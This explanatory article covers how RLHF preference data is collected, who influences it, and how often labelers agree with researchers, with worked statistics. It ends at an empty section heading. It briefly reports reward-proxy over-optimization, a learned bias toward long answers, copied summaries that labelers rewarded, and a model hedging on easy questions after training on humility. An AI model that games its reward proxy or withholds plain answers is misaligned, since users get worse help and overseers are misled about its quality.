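# Whose judgment preference data encodes: researchers, contractors and the guidelines between them

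## How preference data is made and who takes part in it

Preference data records which of two or more answers from a language model a rater judged better. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT use it in post-training, the work they do on a model after it has learned to predict what comes next from a very large body of text. Before post-training, a model continues a question instead of answering it. The RLHF Book, the online edition of a textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without post-training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name, then continued with a governor, a senator and a string of dated news items.

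The best-known way to use preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

Developers ask for comparisons because much of what they want from an assistant has no answer key. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out. Most of the people who make these comparisons are contractors, while the developer's own researchers set the standard they should apply.

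### One comparison, from prompt to model

In an invented example, a tenant types: "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of a stain on the carpet. Write him a message." The developer's current model produces two drafts. Draft A is four blunt sentences, one of which warns the landlord that the law gives him fourteen days to pay. Draft B is longer and softer, asks for an itemised bill, and doesn't mention the law. A labeler (a person paid to produce preference data) reads both and has to pick one. The labeler isn't a lawyer and doesn't know where the tenant lives.

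An angry tenant would probably prefer Draft A, but Draft B is safer on truth because the model may have made up the fourteen days. The choice therefore depends partly on whether helpfulness or truthfulness comes first in the guidelines, the written instructions and worked examples that researchers give to labelers. Researchers can change that order from one task to the next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the model family whose training method became standard. The researchers prioritized helpfulness while collecting training data, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the finished models. A conscientious labeler could pick A under the training rule and B under the grading rule while holding the same opinion of both drafts.

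When a labeler picks the better of two answers, the dataset records the prompt, the winner and the loser. It usually leaves out the labeler's reasons and the strength of the preference. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, labelers marked how much better one answer was on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert the developers reduced each mark to a winner and a loser before training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had each labeler rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

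The developer then trains the reward model on thousands of such records. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* it returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, under which the probability that A beats B is the logistic function σ of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

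Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 0.8 gives about 69%. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs, where *y_w* is the answer the labeler chose and *y_l* the one the labeler rejected:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is small when the reward model already scored the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scored them in the wrong order. If the reward model scored draft B 0.8 above draft A, the labeler's vote for B produces a loss of 0.37. If it scored A 0.8 above B, the same vote produces a loss of 1.17, and the correction to the gap is more than twice as strong. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero.

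Under this formula, a split between two camps of labelers and a mild preference shared by all of them can produce the same reward gap, because this kind of reward model has no input for who was judging. If seven labelers in ten would always choose B and the other three never would, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of B is exactly 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in B's favour. The gap is the same if every labeler would choose B 70% of the time.

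Reinforcement learning is the last step. The assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in InstructGPT's case) adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and an assistant optimized too hard for that proxy can end up with high scores and bad answers. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the assistant's wording moved away from that of the model it started from. No person labels anything at this stage. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on human comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning used a separate set of about 31,000 prompts.

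The labeler's choice of draft B has by now slightly changed the assistant's answers to other people, though it is harder to say how. The assistant may have become a little less likely to state legal deadlines it can't support. But draft B was also longer, so the assistant may instead have learned to write longer answers. One comparison can't separate these explanations, and Lambert lists a bias towards wordiness among the known faults of preference data.

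### The people in the chain

Researchers design the task, choose which models supply the answers, write or approve the guidelines, and settle cases the guidelines missed. At OpenAI, they also answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. Their instructions can affect how the finished assistant behaves. The InstructGPT researchers told labelers to reward epistemic humility, a readiness to admit uncertainty, and the trained model then hedged on easy questions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction was part of the cause, but they did not run an experiment to confirm this.

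Researchers usually get preference data through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages labelers and sells their output. OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through two such firms, Upwork and Scale AI. A vendor affects who does the judging and when, and it often helps set the guidelines too. In Lambert's account of a typical purchase, the buyer and the vendor agree on the instructions after signing the contract. He estimates that a small contract costs around $500,000 and lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers who need labelers for mathematics or code have to book them weeks ahead, and this scheduling can affect which model's answers are compared. Developers want comparisons between answers from the model they are training now, but a buyer that isn't ready when its slot arrives can end up paying for judgments on a model it has little confidence in.

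Labelers choose the response they judge better, and they also interpret the prompt. OpenAI asked them to infer the user's intent and to skip a prompt if its task was very unclear, which gave them some power over which prompts entered the data. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so most pairs had no second opinion to check an odd or careless choice against.

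A quality reviewer, who may work for the vendor or the developer, checks finished work. The reviewer can return a label for correction or remove it, and so changes the data mainly by deciding what stays in. Published descriptions of this step give little detail. Lambert advises buyers to expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems, but does not discuss who decides what to discard or by what standard. The standard matters because removing careless clicks makes the data cleaner, but if the reviewer removes every choice a researcher would not have made, the researcher's judgment replaces the labeler's.

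The customers whose prompts the labelers judge decide what the data is about. When OpenAI's contractors sorted the InstructGPT prompts by use, 45.6% were requests for a piece of writing and 12.4% were open questions. Over 96% of the dataset was in English. OpenAI capped each user at 200 prompts and filtered personal details out of the training set. Customers could not correct a labeler who had misread them. The tenant in the example may have wanted a blunt message and had good reason to think fourteen days was right, but the labeler had only the two sentences to go on.

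Some customers now do the labeling too. Chat applications show users two answers and ask which they prefer, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. These users don't have to guess what the prompt meant, because they wrote it. But people may reward an assistant for agreeing with them, so Lambert asks, in a question inspired by InstructGPT researcher John Schulman, whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers.

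### Whose preferences InstructGPT followed

Ouyang and colleagues named four influences on their data in a section of their paper titled "Who are we aligning to?"

- The labelers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who produced the demonstrations and comparisons directly, and who disagreed with one another on about a quarter of comparisons.
- The researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases, and through them OpenAI as an organisation.
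- The customers, whose prompts reflected what they (and sometimes their own users) found worth asking. The two can want different things: a company may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which those people may not want for themselves.
- The way OpenAI admitted customers. For most of the project it let them in from a waitlist, and the first names on that list came from its own employees, which tilted the customer base towards the company's networks.

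OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives a similar list but leaves out the waitlist and adds the preferences implicit in the company's rules for using its service.

After naming these groups, the researchers claimed only to have shown that the technique could align a model to one particular group of people for one particular use. They said outright that they were not presenting researchers, labelers or customers as "the right source of preferences". OpenAI's summary likewise does not guarantee that the models match the preferences of any broader group.

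The list doesn't show how much each influence matters. When a labeler follows the guidelines exactly, the choice is in a sense the researcher's, but when the guidelines don't mention a point, the choice is the labeler's own. The dataset doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper called for more study of how different instructions and interfaces affect the data and the resulting model.

### Where human comparisons still enter

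InstructGPT was trained in three stages: supervised training on answers that people wrote, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. RLHF drew most of the interest in post-training in 2023, but The RLHF Book now treats it as one component among several. Supervised training still comes first, and preference training shapes style and the qualities that are hard to specify. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, handles tasks where a program can check the result instead of a labeler doing so, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution.

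Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power used to train frontier models. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model popularized verifiable rewards, used about 147,000 processor-hours for R1's reinforcement learning, against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. The scale of such training has risen steeply since. But its share of computing power is a poor guide to its influence on an assistant's manner or values, because checking whether a sum is correct has no bearing on tone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even in mathematics and code, the ability to verify an answer doesn't settle what to reward or by how much. A developer may also care about style or length.

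For open-ended requests, some developers use rubrics, explicit lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. This method can replace human judgments or still depend on them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its rubric judge on the median score that several frontier models give for each criterion. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses human comparisons instead. One model writes the criteria and another scores each answer against them, and both earn reward when the answer that people preferred scores highest, so they still learn to match human preferences.

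Developers can also use an existing reward model instead of collecting new preference labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, did this in its RLHF stage. It took prompts from a public preference dataset, ignored the dataset's human choices during training, and scored responses with an existing open reward model, with a deduction for length. A team that does this adopts the standards built into the reward model, including the guidelines behind it, which the team may never have seen.

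The most direct substitute for labelers is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparison. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He reports that new teams often skip human data because of the trouble and expense. But he also says that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models, and that much of the other human work has moved to writing prompts and to tasks at the edge of what models can do.

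## How often labelers agree with the researchers

When a labeler and a researcher choose between the same two answers, they pick the same one roughly 63% to 81% of the time, according to rates that developers and academic groups published from 2020 to 2023. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so these rates are less impressive than they look. But in the two studies from those years that also measured agreement among researchers, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

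Researchers measure agreement by labeling a sample of 50 to a few hundred comparisons themselves and counting how often labelers made the same choice. The result depends on how many answers the labeler had to choose from, how the researchers handled ties, and how similar the answers were.

### Allowing for lucky matches

Suppose two raters both recognise the best answer in a share *k* of comparisons, and match only by luck in the rest. If luck produces a match with probability *c*, their observed agreement is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives the chance-corrected agreement:

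$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Random picking scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The chance rate *c* is one half with two options and one quarter with four. With four options, an agreement rate of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47, and 38% becomes 0.17. With two options, 77% becomes 0.54 and 73% becomes 0.46. By this measure, 60% on a four-way choice is very slightly better than 73% on a two-way choice.

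Choosing *c* requires more care when one label is much more common than the others. If two raters each mark 90% of items "correct" at random, they will match on 82%. Three experts annotated traces of AI systems at work for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), and their labels were heavily skewed towards "correct". The paper reports raw agreement of 92.6% and a corrected score of 0.853, using a measure that keeps *c* at one half regardless of the skew. When labelers choose between two answers, one half is the natural value, provided the developer randomizes the order of the answers.

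### Two sets of figures in one paper

The earliest agreement rates come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an OpenAI paper. Labelers hired through Scale AI chose among four options. In the sentiment task they picked the happiest continuation of a book passage, and in the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") task they picked the best summary of a Reddit post.

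The paper gives two different accounts of how often these labelers agreed with its authors. According to the main text, the authors agreed with the labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on TL;DR, and with one another about 60% of the time. A table in the appendix on human labeling instead lists 38±2% and 46±2% as the rates of agreement between pairs of labelers. In that table, an author and a labeler agreed 44±5% of the time on sentiment and 38±5% on TL;DR, while two authors agreed 62±5% and 61±5% of the time.

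The table is probably right. Both numbers in the main text exactly match its labeler–labeler row, in the same order, so it looks like they were copied from the wrong row. The margins also fit this explanation. Two authors labeled a sample of 100 queries, while five labelers answered each query in a larger pool, 5% of everything collected. A margin as small as ±2 points is therefore easier to explain for pairs of labelers than for pairs that include an author.

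The correction reverses which task had higher agreement between labelers and authors. It was summaries in the main text's figures, but it is sentiment in the table's. The table also shows labelers agreeing with each other on summaries (46%) more often than with the authors (38%). The margins of error are too wide to make much of this eight-point gap, but a habit that the labelers shared and the authors lacked would tend to produce a gap in that direction. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether a summary copied its sentences from the source, which is a quick way to confirm that it is accurate.

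In both sets of figures, labelers agreed with the authors much less than the authors agreed with one another. On summaries, the corrected score is 0.17 between an author and a labeler and 0.48 between two authors.

### When labelers match researchers as well as researchers match each other

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close this gap, again using Reddit summaries. They gave labelers two summaries instead of four, trained them on examples the researchers had already judged, and checked their agreement throughout the project. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77±2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73±4% of the time.

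The four-point difference is too small to show that labelers understood the researchers better than the researchers understood one another. Each margin is one standard error, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. Both rates also come from one part of the data, comparisons between two summaries by the same small model. Stiennon and colleagues used this part because researchers had labeled more of it than of any other. Across all the comparisons used to train their reward model, they estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73±3% of the time, weighting each labeler by the amount of work they did. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of that data. In the comparisons used for the paper's main results, where labelers judged finished models' summaries against summaries written by people, they also agreed with researchers 73±3% of the time.

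Stiennon and colleagues also tried taking the majority choice of three labelers. Where enough labelers had judged the same comparisons, this raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Discussion had a larger effect among the researchers, who agreed about 95% of the time in cases they had talked over. Because it followed discussion, this rate isn't comparable to the others, but it suggests that discussion could resolve much of the researchers' disagreement.

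A smaller check gave similar results. *LIMA* (2023) describes a model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and tested by asking people to compare its answers with those of other models. On 50 shared comparisons, labelers agreed with the authors 81% of the time and with each other 82% of the time, while the authors agreed with each other 78% of the time. With only 50 comparisons, each rate could easily be off by five points, so the order of the three isn't meaningful.

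Anthropic found a much lower rate in its early work on assistants. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers and labelers agreed about 63% of the time, which they called "poor average agreement". Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.26. The labelers held open-ended conversations with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Anthropic had largely left them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It had also vetted them by the quality of their writing rather than their agreement with its researchers.

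Less guidance may well explain the lower rate, but Bai and colleagues changed too many things at once for anyone to be sure. Judging a reply in a conversation on any topic is a different task from judging a summary of a Reddit post. The rate comes from about 320 comparisons, and the team suspected that these were a poor sample because its reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. In discussing the result, they also don't say how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with each other. A rate of 63% would be about as good as a labeler could do if the researchers agreed 65% of the time on those conversations, but it would be a large shortfall if they agreed 80% of the time.

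Bai and colleagues called their figure low compared with those of Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. The comparison with InstructGPT is shaky, because the agreement rates that paper gave when describing its data were between labelers. Ouyang and colleagues had in turn compared those rates with the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues found between researchers. The two teams thus compared agreement between labelers and researchers, among labelers, and among researchers as though all three were the same measure.

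### Ties and approvals

A tie can count as a disagreement, as half an agreement, or not at all. Stiennon and colleagues dropped every comparison where the labeler or the researcher had no preference. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons where the labeler had expressed more than the weakest available preference. Both choices exclude some of the closest comparisons, which probably raises the measured agreement.

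*WebGPT* (2021), on an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering, reports 74% agreement between researchers and labelers and 73% between labelers. The researchers completed around 100 comparisons that they also gave to every labeler. Labelers could call two answers equally good, and when only one of two raters did so, the researchers counted half a match. This scoring slightly raises the agreement expected by chance. If two raters pick at random, each choosing a tie with probability *n* and otherwise choosing either answer equally often, their expected score is ½ + *n*²/2. If each calls a tie on a fifth of comparisons, chance agreement is 52% instead of 50%, and the chance-corrected score for 74% falls from 0.48 to 0.46. *LIMA* also gives partial credit when only one of the two raters called a tie.

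The highest published figure is the rate at which researchers approved labelers' work after inspecting it, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Safe RLHF* as agreement between the two groups. Labelers ranked answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Researchers at Peking University inspected 10% of the work and approved at least 90% of that sample on average. Approval fell below 80% when labelers had to give one overall preference instead.

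The study's other figures make it hard to read 90% as the share of comparisons on which a researcher would independently have made the same choice. If two labelers each matched a researcher's own choices on 90% of the same comparisons, they would agree with each other on at least 80%, because one or both would differ from the researcher on at most 20%. But the labelers in this study agreed with each other on only 69.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. The researchers may have approved choices that they found reasonable but would not have made themselves, or they may have inspected easier comparisons than the ones used to measure agreement between labelers. A reviewer who sees a label before judging it also has a reason to accept it that an independent rater lacks.

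The drop from 90% to below 80% is still informative, because the researchers presumably approved work in much the same way both times. Agreement between labelers also fell, to 61.7%, when they had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in a single choice. The labeler judging the tenant's letter faced a similar choice between helpfulness and truthfulness.

### The published rates side by side

The number in brackets after each rate is its chance-corrected score. For studies that gave partial credit for ties, this score is an upper limit and assumes the credit was half a point. A dash marks a rate missing from the description of the agreement check.

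| Study and task | Options and chance level | Ties and exclusions | Researcher–labeler | Researcher–researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: happiest continuation | 4 options, 25% | Only texts from the model before preference training | 44±5% (0.25) | 62±5% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues: Reddit summaries | 4 options, 25% | Only texts from the model before preference training | 38±5% (0.17) | 61±5% (0.48) |
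| Stiennon and colleagues: Reddit summaries by one model | 2 options, 50% | Ties dropped | 77±2% (0.54) | 73±4% (0.46) |
| Stiennon and colleagues: all reward-model data | 2 options, 50% | Ties dropped | 73±3%, estimated (0.46) | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues: final evaluations | 2 options, 50% | Ties dropped | 73±3% (0.46) | – |
| *WebGPT*: answers with web sources | 2 options or a tie, at least 50% | Half a match if only one rater chose a tie | 74% (0.48) | – |
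| Bai and colleagues: replies in conversation | 2 options, 50% | Labelers' weakest preferences dropped | About 63% (0.26) | – |
| *LIMA*: answers from competing models | 2 options or a tie, at least 50% | Partial credit if only one rater chose a tie | 81% (0.62) | 78% (0.56) |
| Dai and colleagues: helpfulness and harmlessness apart | Approval of a finished label, chance level unknown | 10% of work inspected | At least 90% | – |
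| Dai and colleagues: one overall preference | Approval of a finished label, chance level unknown | 10% of work inspected | Below 80% | – |

### Why the rates don't form a ranking

*LIMA* has the highest agreement in the researcher–labeler column and OpenAI's 2019 work the lowest, but these figures don't reliably rank the labelers because the number of options they chose from also affects agreement. Correcting for chance only partly fixes this.

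The correction accounts for lucky matches, but agreeing on a four-way choice is still harder than agreeing on a two-way choice. Suppose raters are three times as likely to choose one particular answer as any one of its rivals. If they see that answer and one rival, each rater picks it 75% of the time, two raters match 62.5% of the time, and their corrected score is 0.25. If they see it with three rivals, each rater picks it half the time, two raters match a third of the time, and their corrected score is 0.11, even though their tastes are the same.

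The choice of answers matters at least as much. In the project by Stiennon and colleagues, the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, while the most proficient agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest. In the hardest comparisons, both summaries came from the same trained model, with enough randomness in its wording to make them differ. In the easiest, a weaker model wrote one summary and a person wrote the other. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. A developer could therefore move its published agreement rate by ten points or more just by choosing which answers to compare.

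The pattern also appears when one rater is a model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the competing models widened.

The old rates may not hold for current assistants, because the models behind the table were far weaker than today's and an obvious mistake in one answer makes for an easy choice. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted labelers' choices less well when both answers were good. They noted that good answers may be harder to tell apart, but also that their data had few of them and that two good answers tend to have similar scores. Agreement between labelers and researchers on two strong answers from a 2026 model could be lower than any rate in the table for two-way choices. It could also be higher, if developers now write better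 guidelines.

It is safer to compare scores within a row, where people judged the same kind of material under the same rules. In 2019, labelers judging Reddit summaries scored 0.17 with the researchers, who scored 0.48 with each other. In 2020, on the same kind of post, researchers scored 0.46 with each other, almost the same as before, but labelers scored between 0.46 and 0.54 with researchers. The change in the number of options makes the two years harder to compare, but it doesn't affect the gap within 2019 or the absence of one in 2020. Most likely, the researchers were about as consistent as before and the labelers had moved towards them.

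### What developers report now

The newest researcher–labeler agreement rates in the table date from 2023, but developers may still be publishing such rates, or measuring them without publishing. Reporting was uneven from the start. The quality-control notes in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), another OpenAI project, describe labelers giving each other detailed feedback and talking to researchers over chat, but include no agreement rate.

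Several recent papers measure how often a model agrees with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, an early example, found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 81% between people. Such figures help teams argue that they can use a model as the rater. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, had raters choose either answer or a tie on 300 samples. It reports agreement of nearly 80% between people, up to 90.33% between people and models, and consistently above 90% between models. None of these rates measures whether the people or the models chose what the researchers who designed the task would have chosen.

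*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) comes closer. The researchers had 468 people from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for paid studies, rate 900 answers from AI assistants, and compared their ratings with scores from OpenAI's o3 model. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and suits scores from many raters. The model scored 0.583 against the average of the human ratings, while individual people scored 0.320 against the average of everyone else's. The researchers then read through cases where the model and the people disagreed, and tended to side with the model. They reported this judgment of the labelers as an impression, without giving a rate. They presumably also knew which verdicts came from the model, so a blind check might have come out differently.

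A similar ordering turned up in text coding, where people sort passages into categories for research. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models and crowd workers, people hired online with no expertise required, with human coders on the coding tasks of 14 papers. Agreement with the human coders averaged an alpha of 0.329 for models and 0.199 for crowd workers, and models agreed with the coders more than crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 papers. These scores can't substitute for the missing rates of agreement between researchers and labelers, because sorting passages is a different job from choosing between an assistant's answers, and the coders weren't necessarily the people who had written the instructions.

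Outsiders can't easily calculate the missing agreement rates from public data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open datasets each rater judges a separate set of answers, which leaves no overlap from which to estimate disagreement. Outsiders could relabel a few hundred comparisons themselves, but that would only measure how often the labelers agreed with them. They can learn how often labelers agreed with the developer's researchers only if those researchers do some of the labeling and publish the result.

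## Whether disagreement is error or a different standard

Labelers may agree with researchers on 73% of comparisons, but that rate alone doesn't explain why they disagree on the rest. Suppose a researcher would choose Draft B of the tenant's message, the soft one with no legal deadline, and a labeler chooses Draft A. The labeler may have skimmed A and missed the fourteen-day deadline. Or they may have read both drafts closely and decided that an angry tenant needs a blunt letter more than a cautious one. They may also have had no opinion and clicked A because the form required an answer.

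The dataset records the same label whether a labeler was careless, held a different standard or had no opinion, but collecting more labels would have a different effect in each case. Careless labelers make mistakes on different comparisons, so their errors partly cancel in a majority vote, and the vote moves towards the researcher's choice. If most labelers hold a different standard, the vote moves away from that choice. For example, if the researcher prefers B and 60% of labelers sincerely prefer A, a single labeler matches the researcher 40% of the time, a vote of three 35% and a vote of eleven 25%. If nobody has an opinion, the vote is random however many people take part, unless something irrelevant influences it, such as which draft comes first on the screen.

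Asking the same labeler again a few days later would also help. Someone with a different standard would choose A again, and someone with no opinion could choose either. A careless labeler might switch too, but would usually choose B over several attempts.

Developers often can't run either check because they pay for only one label per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues also usually collected one label, to get through more comparisons, but each labeler drew 10–20% of their work from a shared pool. That overlap can be used to test the simplest explanation, that all the disagreement is error.

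### If every disagreement were a mistake

Assume that each comparison has a right answer, and that researchers and labelers are both trying to find it. A researcher finds it with probability *p* and otherwise picks the wrong one. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Stiennon and colleagues measured 73% agreement between researchers, which gives a probability *p* of about 0.84 that a researcher finds the right answer. A labeler who finds the right answer with probability *q* agrees with a researcher with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Labelers and researchers agreed 72% of the time in the part of the training data with enough shared comparisons, so *q* is about 0.82.

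On these assumptions, the labelers were nearly as accurate as the researchers. They disagreed with a researcher 28% of the time but were wrong only 18% of the time. In almost half of the disagreements, the researcher was wrong.

The model also predicts the effect of voting. Three labelers reach the right majority when at least two of them are right:

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) \approx 0.92$$

The vote should therefore match a single researcher about 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.84 + 0.08 × 0.16). The observed rate was 77%. Each additional vote would raise agreement by less, and agreement could never pass 84%, because even a perfect panel would disagree with a researcher who was wrong.

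The near fit depends on three assumptions:

- Raters make their mistakes independently. If labelers tend to make the same mistakes, voting helps less.
- All comparisons are equally hard.
- The rates describe the same material. In fact, the 73% comes from comparisons between summaries by one small model, while the 72% and 77% come from a different subset of the training data.

Taking a vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, which counts against the idea that the disagreement came entirely from people with no opinion. Suppose 44% of comparisons were obvious to everyone and people guessed on the rest. A single labeler would match a researcher 72% of the time, but so would a vote of three, because the majority of three guesses is no more likely to match than one guess.

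The fit is much weaker evidence against a difference in standards. If labelers as a group wanted the opposite of what researchers wanted on 8% of comparisons, the same arithmetic would predict agreement with researchers of about 68% for one labeler and 74% for a vote of three. Both are only three or four points below the observed rates, and the standard error on labeler–researcher agreement across the whole training set was three points. Random error probably explains most of the disagreement in this project, but the results are also consistent with a real difference of opinion on perhaps one comparison in twelve.

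Some comparisons may have no right answer. Stiennon and colleagues describe a Reddit post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both worries but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. A majority vote would record the broader summary as better, although the three who disagreed may have read the post just as carefully. The researchers picked this case from ten close splits to illustrate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

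### A sign that two groups want different things

The error model makes another prediction, which helps to separate noise from a different standard. With two options, the chance-corrected agreement between two raters is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). If labelers and researchers share a target, the corrected agreement between the groups should therefore be the geometric mean of the agreement within each group:

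$$k_{LR} = \sqrt{k_{LL} \times k_{RR}}$$

Here *L* stands for labelers and *R* for researchers. The formula also holds with four options if raters who miss the best answer choose evenly among the other three. Noise in the labelers' judgments lowers their agreement with each other as well as with researchers. If labelers agree with each other much more than the formula predicts from their agreement with researchers, they probably share a standard that the researchers don't.

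When choosing the happiest continuation in OpenAI's 2019 project, two labelers agreed 38% of the time and two authors 62%. If both groups had applied the same standard, a labeler and an author would have agreed about 47% of the time. The observed rate was 44±5%, so the labelers seem to have been looking for the same thing as the authors, though much less consistently. For Reddit summaries, a shared standard predicts 52% agreement between a labeler and an author, but the observed rate was only 38±5%. That shortfall is between two and three standard errors after allowing for the margins on all three rates, which suggests that the two groups applied different standards.

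The 2020 data is a reason not to read such figures too finely. On comparisons between summaries by one small model, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement between the two groups was 77.7%, but it could not have exceeded about 71% if everyone had judged the same comparisons independently, whatever their standards. Chance may explain the excess, or the rates may cover different comparisons and different labelers. The shortfall on the 2019 summaries would also be weak evidence by itself, but the model trained on those labels provides evidence for the same conclusion.

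### The copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues trained two summarization models on 60,000 labels each, one for Reddit posts and one for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries.

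The team called this a mismatch between what labelers were judging and "the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn". They blamed it partly on labelers who mainly checked for copied sentences. New labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, which made quality control harder, and the team did not catch the habit in time.

Majority voting could not have fixed this. The team already used it in the evaluation, where each of those verdicts was the majority choice of three labelers, over 1,024 posts or articles. Voting removes mistakes that labelers make independently, but when most labelers use the same shortcut, it makes the shortcut look like a consensus. The same would happen with a factual error that most non-experts share. A reward model trained on the votes would learn to reward copying with even more confidence.

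Ziegler and colleagues also suggested that labelers may have preferred copied sentences because they were following their instructions. Under the guidelines, labelers had to mark down a summary for including information that wasn't in the text, but not for copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying models were accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. Models that had first learned from human-written summaries copied far less, but were accurate on only 11 and 20. The researchers wrote that the model trained on labelers' preferences "at least does not lie". They thought the instructions were only part of the explanation, because they don't account for labelers preferring copied sentences to summaries written by people.

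Later evidence on the news articles supports the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own, better-trained labelers also rated an article's first three sentences above the reference summary. This surprised them, so they read a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of these, the labeler had scored the first three sentences at least three points higher than the reference on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The references came from "highlights" on the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably and that the references were a poor standard.

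For Reddit posts, however, later evidence makes it more likely that the 2019 labelers were using a shortcut than that copied openings really made better summaries. Those labelers preferred a post's opening sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but in the 2020 project, simple copying did badly with labelers. The labelers weren't the only difference, because the 2020 team had also filtered the posts and restricted the length of the summaries.

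The copied summaries are therefore a mixed case. On news, the labelers may have noticed real faults in the references that the researchers had overlooked. On Reddit, they probably did apply a standard that the researchers didn't want. The two can't be distinguished from the preference labels, which recorded only which summary the labeler chose. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the best. Two people who disagree about which fault matters more can often still agree that both faults are real. Written complaints might also have exposed the shortcut early, if labelers had repeatedly mentioned only sentences that weren't in the source.

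### Researchers as an imperfect gold standard

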